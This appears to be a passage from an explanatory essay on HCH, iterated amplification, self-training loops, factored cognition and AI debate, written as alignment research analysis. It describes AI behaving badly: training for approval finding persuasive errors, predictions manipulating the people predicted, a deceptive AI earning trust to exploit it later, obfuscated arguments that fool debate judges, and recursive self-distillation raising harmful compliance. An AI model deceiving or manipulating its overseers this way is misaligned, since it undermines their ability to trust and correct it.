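If Hugh repairs nothing, a model that starts out perfect and loses 2% of its right answers per round is right on 82% of questions after ten rounds and 49% after 35. If he repairs a fraction f of the wrong answers each round and the model loses a fraction b of the right ones, its accuracy p approaches f/(f + b). With b = 0.02, this limit is 80% for f = 0.08 and 90% for f = 0.18.

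The model improves in a round only if f(1 − p) is greater than bp. This condition is harder to meet for more accurate models, because they have fewer wrong answers left to repair. At 50% accuracy, f only has to exceed b. At 95% accuracy, f has to exceed 19b, so if b is 2%, Hugh has to repair more than 38% of the remaining errors in every round.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, applied the same formula to a language model that solves a problem repeatedly, seeing its previous solution each time. On problems from two mathematics contests, a small model corrected 3.8% of its wrong answers per attempt and replaced 2.0% of its right answers with wrong ones. These rates imply that accuracy would level off at about 65%. Measured accuracy rose from 54% on the first attempt to 64% after ten more.

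Constant rates are a simplification. If Hugh shares the model's belief that 7 × 8 = 54, his repair rate for that error is zero. Errors build up less on well-founded questions, because Hugh answers the simplest ones afresh in every round. In the task of tracking an item through repeated shuffles, each answer relies on two answers from the level below. If training adds an error of 0.1% at each level, the total error is at most about 0.3% at the second level and 3.1% at the fifth, however many further rounds follow. But a question such as "How far should the model defer to its user?" has no bottom level at which Hugh can look up the answer, so small losses may keep building up.

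### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested a favourable case. Besides the shuffles, they trained models to work out one variable from a list of 64 definitions, add up a function's values over all inputs that fit a pattern, find the root of the tree containing a given point, and find the shortest route through a network of 64 points. Each task included simple questions, such as whether a link joins two points, and the program playing Hugh always received the correct answers to these. The tasks started small and grew whenever the model reached 85% accuracy.

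Training directly on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that divided the questions, although it needed about twice as much computation per question. People might be able to supply that many demonstrations, but the researchers expected real tasks to need far more.

For the shuffles, they also compared the model with the combination of program and model that it was learning from, and the model was always less accurate. The combination was slightly less accurate on questions at one depth than the model was at the depth below, because it needed several of the model's answers to be right. Both losses from the calculation above therefore occurred, but training made them small. The helpers were an average of the model's recent versions rather than the newest one, which seemed to make training more stable in early trials.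 This resembles the mixing of old and new tables that stops the contrary Hugh from alternating.

The shortest-route task is the most interesting for HCH because its recursion isn't well-founded. To name the first step on a route, the program sends the model exactly the same question. It then gets a second suggestion, either from the model or by picking a neighbouring point at random, and keeps the one that the model estimates is closer to the destination. A program that only repeated the model's first suggestion would have accepted any answer. The comparison and the reliable information about links push training towards shorter routes.

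The researchers chose tasks whose answers they could check, and their program already contained a correct way to divide each task. Their results show that training can produce the right answers when the division is good, but don't show that it would correct a bad division.

### Which solution training reaches

When several policies satisfy the HCH equation, training must either settle on one of them or keep moving. The outcome depends partly on where training starts. When Hugh only rephrases 60 + 60, a model already trained on a lot of human writing will probably still answer 120, while one that starts with random answers could settle on 100. Training may also favour whichever policy is easiest to learn, and giving the same answer to every question is very easy.

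Hugh's working habits also select what the next model learns from. Suppose he asks ten copies for a plan and stops as soon as one convinces him. The next model then learns from the plans that convinced him fastest. After several rounds, the models may have become very good at convincing Hugh, even though nobody intended this and the copies didn't coordinate.

A different kind of selection arises when the model's predictions influence the person it predicts. Suppose the model outputs a probability p that Hugh will say yes, and Hugh, after seeing p, says yes with probability 0.4 + 0.4p. The only accurate prediction is p = 2/3. Suppose also that training penalises the model by (1 − p)² if Hugh says yes and by p² if he says no. If the prediction didn't influence Hugh, reporting the true probability would minimise the average penalty. Here, the accurate prediction has an average penalty of 0.222,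 while predicting 100% makes Hugh say yes 80% of the time and has an average penalty of 0.2. Training therefore favours the inaccurate prediction, because it makes Hugh more predictable.

Treutlein and Hudson, in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, analyse this problem for AI systems whose predictions can affect the world. Their follow-up post, *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, considers training that treats the outcome as unaffected by the prediction. In the example, such training would move a prediction of 100% towards 80%, then towards 72%, and eventually to 2/3. Ordinary distillation works this way, because Hugh has already given his answers when the model learns from them. But developers who trained several models and kept the one with the lowest penalty would bring the incentive back.

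Ignoring the influence also doesn't determine which fixed point training reaches. For the Hugh who repeats the majority of three answers, always yes, always no and a coin flip are all accurate predictions. The first two incur no penalty, so selection for accuracy favours them over the coin flip, whether or not they are true. People can drift into such patterns without deliberate selection. Someone who often does what a machine predicts starts to behave more regularly, which makes the next predictions more accurate and easier to follow.

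### Imitation, approval and markets

Besides the predictor that imitates a person, Christiano described two ways to replace the copies. The reward-maximising version looks for the answer a person would rate most highly after consulting the same system. In the market version, traders bet on what a person will say after consulting the market, and their bets supply the prediction.

He hoped that each of the three versions would agree with the person's enlightened judgment and be as capable as the predictor, learner or traders it was built from, which is the upper limit on its capability. He guessed that the reward-maximising version could probably reach that limit and the other two probably couldn't. One likely reason is that an imitator has to give Hugh's answer even when it could find a better one, while a system trained to maximise Hugh's approval can give the better answer as long as he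 recognises it.

That freedom also lets the system offer a worse answer that Hugh finds more convincing. In a tree of Hughs, persuasive errors spread only if one of them happens to write them, whereas training for approval searches for them. Christiano was unsure whether any of the versions would keep reflecting the person's judgment. A more guarded Hugh makes the system safer but less capable, and he left open whether a prudent person could make it both safe and capable. The 2018 experiments used imitation, but he and his colleagues suspected that many important applications would need a reward.

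### Yudkowsky's objections

The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky found exact imitation the most interesting part of the plan. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he argued that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have that person's good qualities and no hidden extra ones. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals. Yudkowsky called this the X-and-only-X problem.

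If the imitation isn't exact, the protection it offers depends on what kind of error remains. A model that behaved just like a slightly less intelligent Christiano would probably be safe. But a model that only passes for human could differ from one in any way that people can't detect. Yudkowsky also argued that imitating someone perfectly is harder than outperforming them, just as it is easier to build a program that beats a great Go player than one whose moves a scholar can't tell from that player's. A model able to imitate people this well would already be extremely powerful, so its builders would need a way to trust it before they could start using it.

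Christiano agreed that nobody should rely on perfect imitation. He expected imperfect models to make many mistakes, and wanted those mistakes to make the models less competent without making them work against people. A smarter overseer, made up of Hugh and copies of the latest model, would look inside a weaker model for signs of harmful side effects. Other methods would be used to search for situations where the model was likely to behave badly. He considered both safeguards hard to achieve, and said that if either proved impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

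One earlier idea was to train a million different predictors and test them against people whenever the predictors disagreed. Yudkowsky objected that this would take a million times as much computation. Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much. He saw ways to reduce the computation, but had become pessimistic about the idea and more hopeful about inspecting models.

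Yudkowsky's other main objection was that a system made of good parts need not be good. If honest people each carry out one step of a computation that none of them understands, their honesty doesn't affect the result. Christiano answered that harmful behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimisation. He wanted to build weak models that don't do such optimisation, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. When Yudkowsky pointed out that the group might itself search for whatever its members would approve, Christiano agreed that the original problem would then return. Yudkowsky also doubted that people who work for only a day could together understand advanced mathematics.

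One objection to amplification uses an example about Go that bears on the question of convergence. In the example, a network's moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, then runs the second for longer and repeats the process. If nobody tells the networks who won, they can only approach whatever the first would have settled on by itself. AlphaGo, which Christiano had used as a model for amplification, could always learn from the result of the game. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

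A process that preserved alignment perfectly on today's tasks might not be enough, because each new model takes on harder tasks and has more ways to act. A spam filter that is harmless while it can only sort messages may do damage once it can send them. A defender can reply that the model doesn't have to learn every human value exactly. If it learns to be helpful and to leave its user in control, small errors may do much less harm, and the user can still correct them. But this reply assumes that these two traits are easier to learn and preserve than the values themselves.

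### Models trained on their own output

Later researchers have studied simpler loops, in which a model generates answers and the next version trains on them. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proves that if nobody selects or corrects the answers, the model's parameters, the numbers that define it, form a martingale. Their expected value after the next step equals their current value, so training doesn't move them in any particular direction on average.

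Random variation can still change the model's answers. Suppose a model answers yes 60% of the time and trains on 100 of its own answers. By chance, 57 or 64 of them might be yes, and the next model copies that proportion. Eventually all 100 answers are the same, and later models never give the other one. The chance of ending with yes is 60%, whether or not yes is correct. As with the Hugh who repeats the machine, nothing in this process corrects a wrong answer, but here sampling also removes the initial variety of answers. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that performance inevitably degrades when models train only on generated data, while a high enough share of real data keeps training stable.

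This result doesn't transfer directly to amplification. In the 2018 experiments, the model trained on generated answers and never saw the correct answers to the harder questions, but it didn't collapse. The program looked up the simple facts again each time and combined them correctly, so those facts kept supplying new information.

In a simple self-training loop, new information has to come from outside. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) represents this by mixing the model's output with a fixed reference, such as human writing. If the reference makes up a share α of the mixture in every round, each round multiplies the model's distance from the reference by 1 − α, so the process is stable but can only converge to the reference. With α = 0.1, about 35% of the distance remains after ten rounds.

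It can end somewhere better if people choose among the model's answers. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, studied a loop in which a person sees K answers and picks one. The next model learns from a mixture of the chosen answers and reference data. They proved that the update is a contraction, with one fixed point, if

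α > 1 − 1/K.

The reasoning is the same as for Hugh's lookups. If two models differ by d, the chance that at least one of K answers differs is at most Kd, so the chosen answers differ by at most Kd. Mixing in the reference reduces this bound to K(1 − α)d, which is smaller than d when α > 1 − 1/K. With two answers to choose from, more than half the data has to come from the reference, and with ten, more than 90%. Nobody yet knows whether the process always converges when the reference's share is below this threshold.

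Without reference data, the process also converges, but to the answers people like best among those the first model could already give. If people prefer one answer to another by 0.1%, a model selected from a very large pool will eventually give only the preferred answer, and if the preference flips, only the other. Reference data prevents such a small change in preference from reversing the outcome. The fixed point then depends on the reference data, its share and people's choices, and neither the data nor the choices have to be correct.

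The theorem also assumes that each model learns its training mixture perfectly. If distillation instead adds an error of at most δ per round, a contraction with factor c keeps the total error from growing without limit. The error settles at no more than δ/(1 − c), which is 0.05 for c = 0.8 and δ = 0.01.

The questions that Hugh answers alone don't provide the reference data that the theorem requires, because it needs reference answers to the same questions that the model is learning, and Hugh can supply those only for easy ones. Hugh also combines answers to different subquestions, whereas people in the loop only choose between complete answers. Amplification can therefore produce a better answer than any copy already gives, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

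An automatic judge can replace the people, with similar consequences. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved for a simple statistical model that repeated training on data the judge approves converges to the judge's own estimate. Suppose the truth is 10, the judge's estimate is 12, the model starts at 5, and each round halves the model's distance from 12. Its estimates over the first four rounds are 8.5, 10.25, 11.1 and 11.6. The first two rounds bring the model closer to the truth, and every later round moves it further away.

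In their main experiment with images, a model first trained on only 500 handwritten digits improved for many rounds by training on the 10% of its own images that a judge rated most realistic. After 40 rounds its error score was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. With weaker judges, the model stopped improving early or got worse. In amplification, Hugh and the copies act as the judge, and the judge changes as the model does. This might correct a bias that a fixed judge would keep, or strengthen a bias that the judge and the model share.

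A model that judges itself has no such outside source. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed training in which a model's reward for an answer is its own confidence in it. They proved that the effect of an initial lack of confidence shrinks exponentially over the rounds, as the model becomes more consistent. But a perfectly consistent model can still be wrong, for example if it is certain that 7 × 8 = 54. With one setting of their rule, each round squares the odds between any two answers. If a model starts out giving a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, it gives the wrong answer 96% of the time after three rounds.

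Wu and colleagues found a way to move beyond a wrong majority, using what they describe as a loop of amplifying and distilling. Their model solves a problem, solves it again with the first solution in view, and is then trained to do in one attempt what previously took several. They proved that, with perfect distillation, the model's first attempt after n rounds is as good as the original model's attempt number n + 1. In much the same way, each round of amplification adds a level to the tree.

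Average accuracy across three small models and five mathematics contests rose from 50.2% to 56.0% on the first attempt, and to 64.1% after ten further attempts. On six problems where the original model's most common answer was wrong, the share of correct answers rose from 5.7% to 12.8%, while two methods that trained on majority answers reduced it slightly. However, the models never split a problem into parts, and no person was involved. The gains support the hope that a model can learn from its own corrections, at least in mathematics, where a second attempt can expose a faulty step.

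A round of training can change a model's traits as well as its accuracy. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as flattery or superstitious optimism, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. When every round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly persisted or faded. In tests with whole documents, they grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs. But when the same model kept training to prefer its latest answers over the original model's, traits such as optimism reliably grew, sometimes to an extreme. That procedure is closer to the reward-maximising version of HCH than to imitation. The result suggests that restarting from a fixed model could limit drift.

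Restarting may matter for safety too. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) had a model answer requests with a harmless cue added, trained it to answer the same way without the cue, and started the next round from the trained model. The models initially refused or safely answered all 20 dangerous requests used for training. When the cue was the word "Excellent", one model's compliance with other harmful requests rose from 31% to 97%, and another's rose from 26% to 94%.

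The cue takes Hugh's place in this loop but contributes no judgment, whereas a careful Hugh might notice the change and correct it. Randomly chosen harmless requests didn't have this effect, but harmless requests that the researchers selected did. The models remained as good at mathematics and following instructions, so tests of ability alone would have missed the change.

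## The factored cognition hypothesis and the formal arguments about it

Amplification can only teach a model what a person and several helpers can work out together, so how much it can teach depends on how much thinking can be divided into separate pieces. Nearly everyone agrees that some can, but they disagree about how much. Several formal arguments bear on the question.

### Versions of the hypothesis

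The weakest version of the factored cognition hypothesis is that isolated workers can solve some hard tasks, such as multiplying two very long numbers. A stronger version covers most of the work that organisations do today, such as comparing two transit designs. Ought's version covers hard intellectual tasks in general, with 15 minutes per worker. In the strongest version, a tree of short-lived copies can match any reasoning that people need to trust, including the reasoning of an AI that learned its subject in ways no person did. Proposals for controlling such an AI need something close to the strongest version, because people who can't follow a model's reasons for recommending a plan can't tell whether the plan is good or a trap.

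In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano put the hypothesis in terms of arguments. They thought it plausible that much of what a model knows can be supported by an argument whose every step a person could understand, even if the whole argument is enormous. They considered this roughly equivalent to the claim that a large HCH tree could compute the answer. The argument doesn't have to resemble the model's own reasoning, which may rely on shortcuts that no person would understand.

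None of these versions specifies how large the tree may be. A hypothesis that is true for trees of unlimited size may be false for every tree small enough to run or to train a model on.

They also require subtasks to be self-contained, meaning that a worker who knows nothing about the rest of the project can do them as well as someone who knows it well. "What did the last three tunnels through clay cost per kilometre?" is self-contained, but "Is the third paragraph of this report too pessimistic?" is not, because the answer depends on the other paragraphs, the readers and the purpose of the report. Hugh can add this background to the question, but for some tasks he would have to add nearly everything he knows. Pointers solve the problem if the background exists in writing, but not if it is a feel for the subject that he acquired over years and can't put into words.

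### One computer step per copy

The simplest formal argument for the hypothesis is that a tree with recursion and pointers can run any computer program. Ought shows this with a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a short list of rules.

The following rules add one to a binary number, starting at its last digit. If the head reads 1, the machine writes 0 and moves one cell to the left. If the head reads 0 or an empty cell, the machine writes 1 and stops. For example, the rules change the last two digits of 1011 (eleven) to 0 and the digit before them to 1, which gives 1100 (twelve).

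A tree can do the same work with three copies of Hugh. Each cell comes with pointers to its neighbours. The first copy receives the rules and a pointer to the last cell, opens it, sees a 1, replaces it with a 0, and sends a pointer to the next cell to the second copy. The second copy does the same, and the third writes the final 1. No copy needs to see the whole number or know that it is adding. Since some Turing machines can run any program, a large enough tree of copies can too.

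This proves little about the hypothesis, because somebody still has to find the right program. If the copies write one themselves, they need to understand the problem well enough to do so. If they search through many programs and keep one whose answers look good, they run a program they don't understand. It may contain mistakes or optimize for a different goal, and the tree inherits these faults even if every copy carries out his step correctly.

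Yudkowsky made this point in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* with a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. An English speaker in a closed room follows written instructions for handling Chinese symbols, and the room as a whole gives sensible replies in Chinese. Searle argued that the person doesn't understand the conversation, and Yudkowsky added that they also can't express their own taste in food when the room orders from a Chinese restaurant. He called a tree in which nobody has the whole picture a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Letting the workers break the rules whenever they thought it right wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know when the computation was doing harm.

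For the hypothesis to be useful, then, the copies must find the answer through steps that they understand well enough to judge.

### What a limited person at each node could compute

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much work they take, gives more detailed results. Researchers model Hugh as a polynomial-time program, which means that his work on a question n symbols long grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n².

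If the depth of the tree is also polynomial, HCH can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding who can force a win in a board game that lasts at most n moves. Hugh can solve it by looking ahead one move at a time. With ten possible moves each turn and a limit of 50 moves, the game can go up to 10⁵⁰ ways, but the tree is only 50 levels deep.

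*Weak HCH accesses EXP* removes the limit on depth. EXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps. The proof uses the chain in which Hugh works out what a computer is doing at one step from answers about the step before. Even exponentially large step numbers are short to write, so Hugh can read each question in the chain and do the small amount of work it requires.

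If all messages have polynomial length, weak HCH can't go beyond EXP on well-founded questions. There are only exponentially many such messages, so an exponential-time computer could fill in the whole table of answers. Pointers remove this limit because they let copies work with numbers and tapes too long for any of them to read. If nobody can tamper with the pointers, the tree can solve every decidable problem.

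These theorems are about the exact solution to the HCH equation, and they assume that Hugh does his small share of the work perfectly. No fast model could learn the exact solution for all of EXP, because some problems in this class provably have no polynomial-time solution. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises a related concern about debate, a method in which two AIs argue before a human judge. Debate can in principle settle any problem in PSPACE, but this doesn't establish that people could supervise models on all those problems. The paper argues that research on such methods should centre on learning rather than on what they can settle in principle.

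### Knowing what the program knows

A tree that runs a program blindly may know much less than the program does. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to define a tree that avoids this. He called a system ascription universal if it is better informed than any computation somewhat simpler than itself. Suppose an AI proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor that an attacker could use to take control. If the backdoor would work, a universal system examining the AI would know about it.

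The definition requires a way of ascribing beliefs to a program. Christiano allowed any reasonable method, as long as the method doesn't do the hard work itself. For example, if a chess program gives up a pawn to develop its other pieces faster, an observer might infer that it values the extra moves more than the pawn. The tree's beliefs are the answers it gives.

Let E stand for an observer's expectations, E₁ for the tree's and E₂ for those ascribed to the program. The tree dominates the program if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about E₁ and E₂,

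E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ].

A tree dominates a program if an observer who learns both of their estimates will always adopt the tree's. If the tree estimates a 70% chance that a tunnel is flooded and the program estimates 20%, the observer will say 70%, not something in between. A universal tree dominates every program, given somewhat more resources than the program has. Christiano hoped that a tree with a budget of kn calls could dominate one with a budget of n, for some fixed number k.

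Whether a tree is universal depends on the observer, because an observer who knows something the tree doesn't won't always side with it. This is a problem for low-bandwidth trees, in which Hugh loses any know-how that he can use only on longer texts. Christiano suggested judging such trees from a similarly limited point of view. He argued that you should be fairly happy with an AI that you would expect to behave well if you didn't know much chemistry, even though it might cause a disaster that a chemist would have foreseen.

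He then looked for programs that a tree might fail to dominate. In his main examples, a computer searches through many programs and keeps one that correctly predicts known answers. A tree seems able to dominate programs that reason from explicit rules, such as a rule that Bob's eyes twitch more when he is lying. The tree can follow the deductions, see that the rules predict the known answers, and conclude that the rules are probably true.

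A physical simulation is harder. If it tracks every atom in a room where Alice and Bob are talking, it implies a lot about both, but it doesn't label the atoms that make up Alice. The tree has to search for a hypothesis that connects the atoms to the people. Christiano hoped that this search would not be much harder than finding the simulation.

Christiano was most concerned about methods that work but are alien to people. He imagined a program that fills a large table with numbers according to a mathematical rule and reads its forecast from one corner. If the forecasts are good, the other entries may also contain information about the world, but nobody knows how to read them. An argument for why the method works could be much longer than the method or much harder to find, or might not exist. He therefore wanted the tree to learn from the program's record. It would look for an interpretation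 of the entries that explained both the rule and its success, and would trust that interpretation if it was simpler than separate explanations of the two.

### The Ramanujan objection

Alex Zhu asked whether HCH could dominate an AI that proved theorems as the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan did. Ramanujan was famous for reaching results through sudden insights that nobody could explain. Mathematicians have verified most of his claims, so Zhu accepted that explicit steps are enough to check such results. But no later mathematician seems to have reasoned in the same way, and Zhu doubted that explicit steps could reproduce the intuitions that led to the results.

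Another participant in the discussion guessed that the copies would have to reverse-engineer the AI, by finding out how and why it works and then reasoning in the same way. This might require a new theory of how to judge mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. The work required could then grow much faster than the fixed multiple of the AI's work that Christiano hoped for. If the AI takes a million steps and understanding it takes ten times as many steps as running it, the tree needs ten million steps. If the work instead grows with the square of the AI's steps, the tree needs a trillion steps for the same AI, and the ratio is even larger for a more powerful one.

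Christiano replied that a universal reasoner may use an intuition "because it works". If an AI has made 1,000 guesses about theorems and 990 were right, the tree can trust the next guess without knowing where it came from. The tree must do more only if the same intuitions also support claims that nobody can check. Even then, it can reason from the AI's record. "This process produces true statements" is a simpler hypothesis than "This process produces true statements when somebody can check them", which is some reason to prefer it.

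He agreed that this reasoning can fail if the process has aims of its own. An AI might give true answers to earn people's trust and exploit it later. Its record would look the same as an honest AI's, so telling them apart would require knowing what was happening inside the AI. Christiano's reply therefore largely answers the objection for theorems that people can check, but not for a deceptive AI, which is the kind of program a universal tree is supposed to detect.

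### Learning a subject one day at a time

The hypothesis is also open to doubt when the copies only need to match human experts. Yudkowsky imagined copies who start the day knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by the end of it, and then stop. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses how the slope of the error changes. A beginner can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but Yudkowsky knew of no comparison that would let a beginner use this method in an engineering design. He thought that even if one existed, someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

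The copies could still run a program that understood calculus, but then each would be like a dog trained to operate a Turing machine. Christiano answered that an experiment was the obvious way to settle the matter. He thought the two sides disagreed about whether cognitive work can be decomposed, and he wanted to find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed.

Christiano had the opposite intuition. He guessed that a ten-level tree of copies with one day each could get from no calculus to general relativity. But any path from the bottom of that tree to the root passes through only ten people, and the person at the root has one day to understand as much as he needs of what the lower levels discover. Cousin_it asked what a typical day would look like at each level, and the thread ends without an answer.

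The root might not have to understand much. Physicists rely on many results they have never derived, and the root could return a pointer to a textbook that other copies had written and checked. But the copies who wrote each chapter would still have to decide which ideas were worth developing, without having learned the subject.

Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of posts on factored cognition, pointed out that one person's thinking is already factored. Most people can't multiply 12 by 17 in a single mental step, so they solve easier problems first, such as 10 × 17 = 170 and 2 × 17 = 34, and add the results to get 204. A century of solitary thought would also consist largely of finding and solving subproblems, so if a tree is weaker than a person with unlimited time, the reason can't be that it divides problems.

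Harth found the weakness elsewhere. Someone who thinks for a century can switch between asking and answering millions of times, and each answer helps them choose a better question. A copy with an hour can do this only a few times, although each answer he receives may contain far more work. In Harth's simple model, every answer increases understanding by a fraction c of its current level, so t answers multiply it by

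(1 + c)ᵗ.

Suppose each answer adds 10% to a copy's understanding but only 0.01% to the solitary thinker's. Ten answers multiply the copy's understanding by 2.6. The solitary thinker needs about 9,500 answers to do as well, but 100,000 answers would multiply their understanding by 22,000. The model assumes that progress keeps compounding at a steady rate, which may not hold for real problems.

Copies also have to put everything they pass on into words. This makes it hard to share a skill that takes many examples to learn. It also makes it harder for a copy to get help choosing his next question, because the best question depends on everything he has just learned, and he would have to write that down too. Harth concluded that choosing the right questions may be about as hard as solving the problem.

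One of Ought's designs would partly address this. It keeps every worker's notes open after the first answer, so later workers can revise the subquestions, and their changes lead to further revisions above and below them in the tree. Workers could then alternate between asking and answering as often as necessary. But each new worker would still have to learn from the notes what earlier workers had understood.

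Harth was more optimistic about debate. A highly intelligent debater could find the best way to divide a problem before the debate began, and the judge would only have to follow it.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the kind of debate closest to HCH, one AI divides its answer into subclaims and the other chooses one to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed subclaim until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to assess. A debate therefore follows one path through a tree that HCH would explore in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this shortcut matters because an argument that a person can judge may be so much longer than the AI's own reasoning that the AI could never write it out.

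In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem with such debates, which they had tested on physics questions with people as both debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion in which nobody could find the faulty step, even if both debaters knew the conclusion was false.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, its conclusion depends on all of them, and exactly one is wrong. Checking one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. The honest debater can't direct the judge to the bad step, and can only report that each step is 99.9% likely to be right. If the judge checks 100 different steps and finds no error, this is only weak evidence that the argument is sound. A judge who initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or obfuscated should still think there is a 47% chance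 that it is obfuscated. To reduce that to 5%, the judge would have to check 948 steps.

The dishonest debater can construct such an argument without knowing which step is wrong. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a claim A that is about 50% likely to be true, then asserts "A" and "If A, then F". In formal logic, "If A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false, so one of the two assertions must be false, but nobody knows which. The debater then defends "A" by picking another uncertain claim, B, and asserting "If B, then A" and "If 'If B, then A' is true, then A". The debater splits the other assertion in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

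Barnes and Christiano also give an example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater might claim that it has no factors because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is wrong. But anyone who could reliably tell which one to dispute, for any choice of X, could use this to find the factors.

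They doubted that this particular argument would fool a judge, since searching for factors looks much harder than following a proof that the test works. The physics questions were more worrying, because it seemed possible to build dishonest arguments that looked like honest ones for all of them. Two of the honest arguments already had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favour the honest side.

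This greatly reduced what Barnes and Christiano expected debate to achieve. The original theorem covered PSPACE, and they had extended it to NEXP, a class that contains all of EXP. Both results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the faulty step. For debaters with realistic limits, Barnes and Christiano expected debate to solve only problems in a class called MA. In these problems, a debater can write out a complete proof that a fast checker, which may use random numbers, can verify, so no debate is needed.

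Iterated amplification has a similar problem. A person may divide a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. We can't always tell this case from one where the division is good and the answer is right without unpacking the whole tree.

The ideal HCH tree avoids the problem because it unpacks everything. Its copies could try all of the roughly 10³⁰⁸ numbers that might be the smaller factor of RSA-2048, and one copy would find it. The factored cognition hypothesis could therefore be true for trees of unlimited size while a trained model still failed on the same questions.

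### Prover-estimator debate

Barnes and Christiano noted that people could still trust a large argument if it would take many errors to overturn its conclusion. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a debate protocol. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true, but doesn't have to find the error. Alice then chooses a subclaim and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim until human judgment settles the last one.

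Alice's reward increases with the gap between Bob's probability and the one implied by his next set of estimates, provided that she named the right direction. At the last level, human judgment replaces those estimates. Suppose she divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither of them can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, so his estimate is wrong by only 0.1. If she hides another error in the same way at the next level, the difference falls to 0.01, so she gains almost nothing by hiding an error that she can't find herself.

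The main theorem has two parts. If an honest Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can guarantee herself a minimum average reward, whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can keep her average reward close to what her share of correct answers deserves. This Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice if each claim has few subclaims. The computing power he needs includes a factor of 2³ʳ for r subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

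An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More precisely, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion's probability of being wrong must be at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ. Suppose a drug works if most studies support it, and 60 out of 90 do. At least 15 of those 60, a quarter, would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. But if a conclusion depends on 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100. Even if each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could be certain to be false, because there might always be exactly one bad step.

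Without stability, a dishonest Bob could cast doubt on a true conclusion while giving nearly accurate estimates for every step. The rules therefore reject some correct arguments, including many long mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for such claims and debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

Their guarantees also hold only on average over questions. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him with a procedure that needs the correct answers, so in practice, training would have to find him. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the 2026 revision corrects it.

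### A simpler method and its limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) gives simpler rules for the same class of problems. Alice divides her claim and says which subclaims are true. If Bob shows that too few errors would overturn the conclusion, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim for them to continue with. He picks it at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument, so he doesn't need to know which subclaim is false.

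If Alice's conclusion is false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim at each level. Over d levels, he therefore catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. The following figures are for five levels, with 99 subclaims in each division.

| What the conclusion requires | ρ | Claims at the bottom of the tree | ρ⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority, and 66 subclaims support it | about 4 | 9.5 billion | about 1,000 |
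| A majority, and 50 subclaims support it | 50 | 9.5 billion | 313 million |
| All 99 subclaims | 99 | 9.5 billion | 9.5 billion |

In the first case, about 3,100 debates are enough to catch a false claim with 95% probability. In the last case, random checking takes no less work than examining the whole tree.

These rules improve on prover-estimator debate because they work for each question rather than only on average, and because honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does. Alice must still be able to find a stable division and answer its subclaims correctly.

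Both theorems also use human judgment as the standard of truth at the bottom of the tree. If the judge believes that 7 × 8 = 54, an honest debater who says 56 will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the unsolved problems.

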